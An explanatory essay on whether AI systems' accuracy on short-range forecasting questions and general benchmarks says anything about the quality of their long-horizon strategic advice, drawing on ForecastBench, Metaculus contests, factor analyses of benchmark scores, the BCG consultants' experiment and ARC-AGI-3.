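# Uneven AI Abilities and Trust in Strategic Advice: How Far Competence Carries Across Domains

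## Why accuracy on checkable questions is used to judge strategic advice

Strategic advice is advice about which course to take when the results are years away, hard to reverse and dependent on how others react. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give such advice, and several companies have built specialized forecasting systems on top of them. People who receive the advice cannot yet check it against results, so it is natural to judge it by how the same system did on questions whose answers are now known, such as mathematics problems or forecasts of the next month's oil price. Whether this is sound depends on whether AI competence is one general ability or a set of uneven skills.

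A government deciding whether to commit to a 20-year programme of nuclear power stations might consult a model with a strong record on several hundred questions about elections, commodity prices and company filings, all of which resolved within months. The stations would take perhaps a decade to build, later governments could not easily recover the money, and the outcome would depend on fuel prices, neighbouring countries and technologies that do not exist yet. If the model recommended the programme and the advice was bad, the officials would not find out until the 2040s, if at all. Advice on an arms-control treaty would pose the same problem, and the outcome would also depend on how a rival reacted.

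Forecasting companies have begun to sell to customers like these. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British startup, has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its sector.

### The inference in steps

To get from the model's record to its recommendation, the officials need four things to be true:

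1. The record is accurate.
2. The accuracy comes from skill, and not from luck or from answers that leaked into the model's training data or search results.
3. The skill is the one that the strategic question demands.
4. The skill holds up when the horizon stretches from months to decades.

A chain of inferences like this is less likely to hold than any single step in it. If each of the four steps were 80% likely to hold given the ones before it (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance that all four hold would be about 41%.

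The inference matters most to proposals that keep AI systems as advisers and leave decisions to people. These proposals rely on people to reject bad advice. People can check the steps of a mathematical proof, and they can wait to see whether a forecast for next month comes true. They can do neither with a 20-year commitment, so their decision depends largely on the adviser's record on other questions. If that record is uninformative, the people nominally in charge are approving recommendations with little basis for judging them. They may also ignore an adviser that deserves a hearing. Ben Wilson, a research engineer at Metaculus, which runs a public forecasting platform, gave the same reason for measuring AI forecasters, saying that people need to know at what point they can rely on AI forecasts (Metaculus, 2026).

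### Four parts of strategic judgment

The recommendation to build the power stations combines several kinds of judgment. It requires forecasting events, such as the price of gas in 2035, and estimating the effects of each option, such as how much cheaper or cleaner electricity would be with the stations than without them. It also requires coming up with the options, including ones that were not in the brief, like a smaller programme with an exit clause. Finally, it requires weighing the aims against each other, such as cheap power against a small risk of a serious accident.

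Only event forecasting has a well-developed scoring method. Estimates of what an option would cause are much harder to score, and delay is only part of the reason. The effect of building the stations on electricity prices is the difference between prices with the stations and prices without them. If the government builds the stations, people in 2046 will be able to observe only the prices with them.

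Conditional forecasts can be scored, but even an accurate one can mislead a government choosing between policies. The forecaster states how likely an outcome is under each course the government might take, and the forecast for the course it does take is scored in the ordinary way. Suppose that relations between two rivals are good half the time and bad half the time, and that the rivals sign an arms-control treaty in 80% of the good periods and 20% of the bad ones. Conflict follows in 5% of good periods and 25% of bad ones, whether or not they sign. Conflict then follows 9% of signings and 21% of refusals. A forecaster who gives those two figures is accurate, but a minister who reads them as the effect of signing will wrongly conclude that the treaty more than halves the risk of conflict.

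Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, makes the same point with elections and recessions. It describes a partial remedy in which the forecaster gives separate probabilities for each combination of background conditions, which is tedious for people but easy for an AI system. In the treaty example, separate figures for good and bad periods would immediately show the lack of effect. The remedy works only if the forecaster has thought of the conditions that matter, and according to the post, nobody has yet studied how well it works in practice. The post also reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Some of their skill was lost even though conditional questions are only slightly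 different from ordinary forecasting.

The other two parts are even harder to score. People can rate a list of proposals, but no event will reveal a better option that nobody listed. No outcome can settle how much accident risk to accept for cheap electricity, since people who agree on every probability may still disagree about that.

### How forecasts are scored

A resolvable question is one whose correct answer becomes known soon enough to score the person or system that answered it. Typical examples from a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file initial papers for a stock-market listing before 15 March.

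Long-range forecasts are often hard to score even after their dates have passed. When Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, reviewed past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, it found that many were worded too vaguely to judge and few included probabilities. One forecast from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can mark it right or wrong without deciding how accurate a forecast must be to count as "reliable". The forecasts also usually lacked a simple baseline for judging how hard they had been. As a result, most of the good records are of short-range forecasts.

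A single outcome can't show whether a forecast of 80% was right or wrong, so the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions.

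The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Take a forecaster who believes the chance is 80% and states some probability *q*. The expected score is 0.8(1 − *q*)² + 0.2*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − 0.8)² + 0.16. Only the squared term depends on *q*, and it disappears when *q* is 0.8. Claiming 95% in order to sound confident would add 0.0225 to the expected score. (For forecasts of a whole range of values, such as a future oil price, the continuous ranked probability score does the same job.)

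An adviser can score well on each kind of question separately and still give a set of answers that cannot all be true. For example, a candidate cannot be more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one, but Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) report in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that AI forecasters, which usually take each question on its own, commonly break rules like this. They trained a second model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and reconcile them. This lowered the Brier score of a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 by 9.3% and cut the inconsistencies by 82 to 90%, so the problem looks fixable. It still matters for planning, because a 20-year energy plan rests on dozens of linked probabilities.

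A Brier score and a mark on a mathematics test are in different units, so comparing performance across tasks requires another measure, such as rank correlation, which uses only the order in which the models finish. It is 1 when two orderings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose five models finish first to fifth on a forecasting test, and on a strategy exercise the top two swap places and so do the bottom two. The most common version, Spearman's, takes the difference in rank for each model (here 1, 1, 0, 1, 1), squares and adds them to get 4, and computes 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. With only five models, a random shuffle would produce agreement at least this strong one time in fifteen.

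### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

The best AI systems now predict checkable outcomes about as well as very good human forecasters. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people chosen for their exceptional record on short-range questions. Some of its questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, and the benchmark generates the rest automatically from databases on subjects such as economic figures, share prices and armed conflicts.

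In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By April 2026 the gap had shrunk to 0.017, and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected parity for that November, with a wide margin of error. In July 2026, four months before the projected date, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, which led the group, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. A p-value of 0.41 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance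 about 41% of the time. These results don't show a clear difference in accuracy, but they don't establish that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate either.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when the Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. The newest models answered none of the same questions as the original superforecasters, so the Institute adjusts statistically for how hard each set of questions was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that forecasts collected from people at one time can't be fairly compared with those of systems that keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The Institute itself warns that the adjustment grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

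It is also somewhat unclear what the market questions measure, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price along with each question, and a system can do well by repeating it. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August had beaten that price by more than luck would explain across so many attempts. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Matching a good market takes some competence, but a score earned that way is weak evidence of judgment that would hold up where there is no market to consult, as with a 20-year energy policy.

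Leaked answers are less of a problem in forecasting than in most AI testing, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made. They remain a problem for tests on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from May, describes one system that slightly beat the superforecaster median on questions that had already resolved, scoring 0.108 against 0.111 (lower is better), and notes that some of the system's search results had leaked later information.

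The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in the spring of 2026 people took the top two places and an AI system from the startup Preseen came third. On 5 September an AI won for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, and that one man in Texas built the winner in less than 150 hours. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and with only about fifty questions, luck can affect the results considerably. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, calls the recent Cup placings something closer to exhibition results.

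Metaculus runs a stricter comparison in its FutureEval series, which avoids the problem with the 2024 baseline by having a team of ten selected professionals and a team of the ten best bots forecast the same questions in the same season. The bots trailed by 20.03 points per question on Metaculus's scale in the second quarter of 2025, and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest gap was 0.26 points, still in the professionals' favour but far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every individual bot.

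For questions that resolve within months, the officials can be fairly confident that a leading system's record is accurate, and reasonably confident that it reflects skill. This does not establish that it is the skill they need, or that it holds over longer periods. The Cup's horizon is four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, though competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this rigorously. Accuracy may also depend on the subject. Astral Codex Ten observes that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated progress in AI itself year after year, possibly because they usually start from historical frequencies, which works badly there.

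### Two expectations

One view is that competence is largely general. A single general capability factor, a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across models and benchmarks, would then also affect strategic judgment, and a model that forecasts elections better than its rivals would probably judge a 20-year policy better too. The other view is that competence is jagged, meaning that success on one task is a poor guide to success on another, even when the two look alike to people. In that case, a strong record on spring oil prices would give the officials little evidence about the model's judgment on reactors.

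If competence is general, models should rank in roughly the same order on tasks that resemble strategy as they do on resolvable questions, so rank correlations should be high. If competence is jagged, the correlations should be low, or even negative in some cases. A high correlation would help the officials choose between advisers, but they would still need to know whether the best one available is good enough to follow.

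## One general factor in benchmark scores

Researchers can test how general competence is across tasks whose answers they can mark. Hundreds of models have taken some of the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of such tasks, and most of the scores are public. Since 2023, several groups have analysed these scores with methods that psychologists developed to study people. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explained this.

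Language models show the same pattern, and by most measures more strongly than people do. The implications for a 20-year energy policy are much less clear, because none of the studies tested strategic judgment.

### How factor analysis works

Suppose five models take three tests and get these percentages of the questions right (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
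|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| E | 30 | 30 | 55 |

Model A comes first or second on every test, and D and E always take the bottom two places. The correlations between the tests are therefore high: 0.8 between mathematics and both coding and science, and 0.7 between coding and science.

Factor analysis tries to explain such correlations by something that the tests share. The analyst first puts every test on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. With a single factor, each score then has two parts:

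score = loading × ability + a part specific to the test

Each model has a single ability value for all the tests. Each test has one loading, which is how strongly its scores reflect that ability. The specific part of a score is everything else that affects it, such as an awkward answer format or a topic that the model's training happened to cover. The method assumes that the specific parts of different tests are unrelated.

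Under that assumption, two tests are correlated only because both depend on ability, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. In the example, coding and science must have the same loading, because each gives 0.8 when multiplied by the loading of mathematics. The product of the coding and science loadings is 0.7, so each is √0.7, or about 0.84, and the loading of mathematics is 0.8/√0.7, or about 0.96. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance (the differences between models on that test) that ability accounts for. That share is 91% for mathematics and 70% for each of the others, an average of 77%.

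With only three tests, the three correlations determine the three loadings, so the example can't show whether one factor is enough. Ten tests have 45 correlations and only ten loadings, so a single factor may fail to reproduce all the correlations. The analyst then adds a second factor, and perhaps a third. To decide when to stop, several of the studies below ran the same analysis on a table of the same size filled with random numbers, and kept only the factors larger than those from the random table.

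Other studies use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variance as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the rest. In the example, the first component gives the three tests nearly equal weights (0.59, 0.57 and 0.57) and captures 84% of the variance, compared with 77% from factor analysis of the same data. PCA's figure is higher because, as Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, PCA has no term for the part specific to each test, and so treats quirks and measurement error as if they were shared. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable, and those from PCA tend to be higher.

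### The first three studies

In the earliest of these studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models of the GPT-3 generation on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. They found three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variance. They interpreted these as comprehension (33%), language modelling (predicting the next word in a text, 31%) and reasoning (17%), and concluded that the capabilities of language models are not monolithic. Their result on instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions, particularly supports the jagged view. Models that had been through it tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50).

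The three-factor solution fitted the data poorly, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to the small sample. It scored 0.70 on one common measure of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.90. The factors correlated with each other at between 0.22 and 0.51, and the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. A more general ability could influence all three factors, so finding three is weaker evidence against generality than it may seem.

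Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models, which they selected by removing near-copies from 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The models had taken 12 tests, which Ilić and Gignac sorted into four groups modelled on human abilities, such as quantitative knowledge and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. According to Kearns, the four groups did not fit the data acceptably. The data did fit a structure with one general factor that affected every test, with an average loading of 0.81, and a smaller factor shared by reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50% that Ilić and Gignac give as usual in people.

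In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) aimed to predict the performance of future models. They applied PCA to the scores of 77 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, from 21 families. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three about 97%. The second component emphasized mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

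These components also predicted performance outside the eight benchmarks. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues worked out how component scores related to performance on agent tasks, which take many steps and require tools. That relationship accurately predicted how well GPT-4 did on such tasks. The officials would like to make the same kind of inference, from simple tests to complicated work, although the agent tasks, like the benchmarks, were ones that a program could score.

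All three studies describe models that are now several generations old, and they are best read as history.

### Later results and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The general factor has persisted in newer models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They needed only one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, which implies that any two benchmarks should correlate at about 0.58 or more (0.76 × 0.76).

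A simpler comparison leads to much the same conclusion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, calculated the rank correlation between every pair of about 15 benchmarks. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A coding test therefore ranks models much as a mathematics test does, and the expectation of high rank correlations holds for the tests people have built so far.

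This regularity is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. A simple average across benchmarks would be misleading, because most models have taken only a few of them and some benchmarks are far harder than others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They estimated a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, so as to match the known scores as closely as possible:

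expected score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the slope is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, a model one unit above that should score 73%, and a model two units above should score 88%. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take.

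Ho and colleagues say that they chose a single number for simplicity and that it cannot capture everything about a model. Their formula still accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. The capability estimates also accounted for 85% of the variation in a measure that was not among the 38 benchmarks, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. Single benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%.

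The exceptions vary by company. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies optimize for different things.

The same tendency appears in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a PCA of the data behind the ECI. The first component captured about half of the variance, and all of its weights were positive. The second gave high positive weights to tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to video understanding and very hard mathematics. The author was unsure how to interpret this combination until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component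 were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 was at the opposite end.

The "Claudiness" component is only borderline significant, but it shows how a single general score can hide differences that matter to a buyer. Two models with the same ECI score may differ considerably in office work or mathematics, and officials who looked only at the index would miss this. The component is also relevant to why scores rise together, since a developer that works on many skills at once could produce a general factor without any single underlying ability.

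### Why the studies find different numbers of factors

The first factor accounts for 33% of the variance in one study and 90% in another. Much of this difference comes from the choice of tests, so the studies don't necessarily disagree about the models. Burnell and colleagues included several tasks that directly measured next-word prediction, and these formed the core of their language modelling factor. Later studies left such tasks out, so that factor could not appear. A narrow set of tests also makes competence look more general than a varied one does. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90% from only five benchmarks, all text-based tests of knowledge, mathematics, science or coding. Epoch AI got about half from a much more varied set, which included video, spatial puzzles and a factory-building game.

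The choice of models has a similar effect. A sample that ranges from tiny to enormous models contains large differences in overall quality, which affect scores on every test and strengthen the first factor. Samples also differ in how many near-copies they contain, since thousands of public models are slight modifications of a few originals.

Missing scores add further uncertainty. Ruan and colleagues were missing less than 1% of their scores, so how they filled the gaps hardly matters. Krakauer had only 42% of the possible scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks, and based the main result on the 19 models with scores on all five chosen benchmarks. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. These filled-in values follow the pattern in the rest of the table, and may make it look more consistent than it is.

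### Years of progress and differences in size

Mixing models from different years can create a general factor even when there is none within any year. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, will rank below Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, on almost any benchmark. Suppose two tests are uncorrelated among models of the same generation, but the average score on both rises by four standard deviations from one generation to the next. In a sample with equal numbers from each generation, the tests will correlate at 0.8. Epoch AI warns that, for this reason, its own correlations depend on the range of models included.

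Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysing how far each model fell above or below the line. The average correlation between benchmarks dropped from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Progress over time seems to explain part of the general factor, but not all of it. Its true contribution could be larger, since a straight line can't fully remove progress that speeds up, and the remaining trend would be common to all the benchmarks.

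The paper's title refers to a more striking claim, that the general factor rose and then fell. The first component captured 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. However, the earlier figure is based on eight models and the later one on four. Four models can produce at most three components, so the first would capture at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm the change. These figures are therefore weak evidence that specialization is increasing, though it may well be.

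Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and found that seven of the ten correlations among the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as specialization beneath the general factor, but much of the negative correlation follows from arithmetic. The component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative, including those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and coding (0.53).

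Kearns makes a different criticism, arguing that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size, the number of parameters (values adjusted in training). Larger models do better on most tests. The thesis is about construct validity, or whether a test measures what it claims to measure, and uses results for 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, and size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

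Kearns then made two changes to the method. Size became an explicit influence on the abilities, and an S-shaped curve replaced the straight line between ability and score. Three factors, with 41, 36 and 14% of the shared variance, replaced the dominant one. This may not support the criticism, because Kearns got almost the same shares (41, 37 and 14%) using the S-shaped curve without any information about size. The curve, rather than the adjustment for size, may therefore have split the factor. A simpler calculation in the thesis also suggests that size explains only part of the correlation between scores. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted by size alone from each score, the average correlation between the puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Some of the remaining correlation could reflect the amount and quality of training data, which the number of parameters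 does not capture.

Even a factor that survives these adjustments only summarizes correlations, and it need not correspond to any single ability inside the models. In the early twentieth century Godfrey Thomson, one of the critics of Spearman's theory whom Krakauer discusses, argued that overlap between tests could by itself produce a general factor. If there are 100 small, unrelated skills of equal importance, and each test draws on 80 of them at random, two tests will share about 64 skills and correlate at 64/80 = 0.8. A new test that used few of the same skills would correlate much less with the old tests, however strong the factor among them was.

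### The unknown loading of strategic judgment

In the one-factor formula, the correlation between two abilities is the product of their loadings on the general factor, so the officials would need to know the loading of strategic judgment as well as that of the benchmark. If a forecasting benchmark and strategic judgment both have loadings of 0.9, their correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If strategic judgment has a loading of only 0.3, its correlation with the same benchmark is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

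If scores on both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.81 means that the one of two advisers with the better benchmark score is also the better strategist about 80% of the time. At a correlation of 0.27, this falls to about 59%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Nobody knows the loading of strategic judgment, because estimating it would require reliably scored strategic advice. One reason to guess that it is high is that the analysis of 156 models covered many different benchmarks, and all had loadings of at least 0.76. A new benchmark of the same general type would probably have a similar loading.

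But the benchmarks in these studies consist mostly of self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, because those are easy to mark, so they are not a random sample of intellectual work. Developers also know many of the benchmarks in advance and can train for them. A 20-year policy differs in these respects. Epoch AI suggests checking whether an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark would follow the general pattern. It adds that outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

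Haznitrama and colleagues come fairly close to such a check. They adapted three psychological tests for people: completing a pattern of shapes, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks, which suggests that the general factor extends to tasks that look quite different from the usual ones. The image version of the pattern-completion test alone correlated at only 0.09 with that average. With ten models at most, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the result does little more than show that exceptions are possible. A loading can even be negative, as it appears to be for some long-range forecasts on which models with higher ECI scores did worse.

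The product rule also ignores any narrower skill that two tasks share. Strategic advice is partly forecasting, so a model that is unusually good at estimating probabilities, given its general ability, should carry some of that advantage into its advice. The officials could then learn more from a forecasting record than the product of the loadings implies. The median benchmark correlation rose only from 0.68 to 0.79 when two benchmarks belonged to the same category, which gives a rough idea of how much this could matter.

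### Choosing among the leading models

The officials will probably choose from a handful of the best systems available, and correlations between tests shrink when the candidates are similar in ability. The median correlation between tests in Epoch AI's comparison is 0.73. If one of two tests with that correlation is used as the measure of ability, ability accounts for 0.73² = 53% of the variance on the other test, leaving 47% to other factors.

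Now consider only a group of models whose ability varies half as much. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the part due to ability falls to a quarter of its former size, from 0.53 to 0.13. The rest stays at 0.47. Ability now accounts for 0.13 out of 0.60, or 22%, and the correlation is the square root of that, about 0.47. (If the first test is itself an imperfect measure, and the spread of the underlying ability halves, the correlation falls further, to about 0.40.)

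The spread among leading models may be narrower still. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 was 1.25 units above Claude 2.0, while the ten best models were all within about 0.2 units of each other, roughly a sixth of that distance. If the spread shrank in the same proportion, a correlation of 0.73 would fall to about 0.18. These figures are rough, because 0.73 is a rank correlation and the calculation applies to ordinary correlations. Of two advisers, the one that did better on the first test would also do better on the second about 76% of the time in the full range of models, 66% with half the spread, and 56% with a sixth of it.

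A low correlation within a narrow group of models is not always a reason to worry. If the leading models have almost the same general ability, choosing the second-best sacrifices little general ability. They may still differ a good deal in strategic judgment, but those differences would come mainly from abilities specific to strategy, which general benchmarks don't measure. The general factor is therefore much more useful for ruling out weak models than for choosing between strong ones.

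### Ranking advisers and knowing whether to follow one

Even a perfect correlation would only rank the advisers. Factor analysis begins by putting every test on the same scale, which removes information about the models' absolute performance. Suppose the five models in the invented example took a fourth test, on 20-year plans, and got 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1% of them right. Their scores would correlate perfectly with their mathematics scores, and Model A would be the best adviser available even though 19 out of 20 of its plans would be wrong.

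The ECI tracks difficulty, but it has the same limitation for strategy. Its scale has no natural zero, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and measured everything else relative to it. They note that GPT-5's capability of about 2.6 means little by itself. On a test with a slope of 1, the formula gives a model at 2.65 an expected score of 84% if the difficulty is 1 and 16% if it is 4.3. Strategic questions have no known position on this scale, and placing them would require scored answers to at least some of them.

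The officials would also need to know how well human experts answer the same questions. An adviser that is right 40% of the time might be worth following if the experts are right 30% of the time, but not if they are right 60% of the time.

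## Uneven performance: the consultants' experiment and ARC-AGI-3

Factor analysis can show whether the models that do best on one test also do best on another, but a model can score higher than other models on both and still fail at things people find easy. The word "jagged" usually refers to this second kind of unevenness, and most of the evidence for it comes from comparing AI systems with people.

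The term "jagged" has two main origins. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) described an irregular boundary between tasks on which AI helps people and tasks on which it makes their work worse. Two tasks that look equally hard can fall on opposite sides of it. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote on X of "jagged intelligence", meaning the uneven performance of the models themselves. How well a model performs a task can differ from how much it helps a person do it, since the person might catch the model's mistakes, or be misled by a model that is usually right.

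### The consultants' experiment

Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran their experiment in May and June 2023 with 758 consultants from the management consulting firm BCG. The experiment used GPT-4, then the most capable model available and now many generations old, so the results don't show what current AI can do, but they are still informative about how people use AI advice. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) published the peer-reviewed version under the same title in the journal *Organization Science*, with several added checks.

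Every consultant first did a baseline task without help. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it.

About half of the consultants (385) had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and take it through 18 steps, including a list of ideas, a market analysis and a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 did such work well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster. Graders scored quality from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 4.4 without AI to 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and training, a gain of about 32%. (The 40% figure that VentureBeat and others reported comes from the 2023 working paper.) Consultants who had done worse on the baseline task gained the most.

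The other 373 consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers ran several rounds of pretests to find a case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong without a good deal of guidance.

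Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given GPT-4 and training. On average, AI users were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the training didn't protect people from the model's mistake.

### Whether people can spot the boundary

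These consultants had good reasons to notice the problem. The case resembled ones that BCG uses in job interviews, their performance could affect their bonuses, and they were free to ignore GPT-4. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the consultants relied on it too much. Those using AI finished 18 to 30% sooner than those without it, which supports this conclusion.

The experiment gives only indirect evidence of how well consultants can tell where GPT-4 will fail. No consultant worked on both the shoe and the brand case, and the main results don't include the consultants' predictions of where the model would fail. They did fail to correct a bad answer to a familiar kind of question, but they might have done better if someone had asked them beforehand how far to trust the model on this case.

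The most worrying result for strategic advice is that AI made both right and wrong recommendations seem more coherent and persuasive. A separate set of graders, who did not know which brand was right, scored the recommendations on these qualities. The average was 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4 and 7.3 with GPT-4 and training.

If the brand case had had no correct answer, the researchers would have had only these ratings and would have concluded that AI helped. Officials reading a 20-year energy plan are in roughly the same position. They can judge whether the argument is coherent, but in the brand case AI improved coherence while making the conclusion less accurate. The shoe task also relied on ratings, but polish is unlikely to explain all of its 32% gain, because the gain was larger when Dell'Acqua and colleagues had shoe design experts grade the work again.

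### What one chosen task cannot show

The experiment shows that at least one task that looked like ordinary work to the people doing it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. It can't show how common such tasks were. The researchers looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the 19-point loss is not an estimate of AI's effect on typical consulting work, or even on typical tasks beyond GPT-4's abilities. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single task is a limitation, and note that their preregistered plan did not include the idea of a jagged frontier.

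BCG's *Generative AI Instantly Elevates the Aptitude of Knowledge Workers* (2024) reports a later experiment at the same firm, in which consultants with AI improved by up to 49 percentage points on data-science tasks outside their own skills. This was a follow-up rather than a replication, because the tasks were hard due to the consultants' lack of skill, whereas the brand case was hard for the model.

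The boundary has also moved since 2023. François Candelon, who ran the experiment for BCG, told VentureBeat that the boundary was shifting constantly as the models changed. A current model might well solve the brand case, but that would not show which cases it still gets wrong. A consultant who had learned GPT-4's weaknesses by experience would have to learn the new model's weaknesses too.

### ARC-AGI-3

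A benchmark of small puzzle games is a more recent example, and shows how fast a gap can close. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one unlike existing games so that general knowledge would help little.

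The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, in the sense that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The foundation dropped games that fewer people finished. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes. Many games had six or more solvers, but the average person does not solve every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48%.

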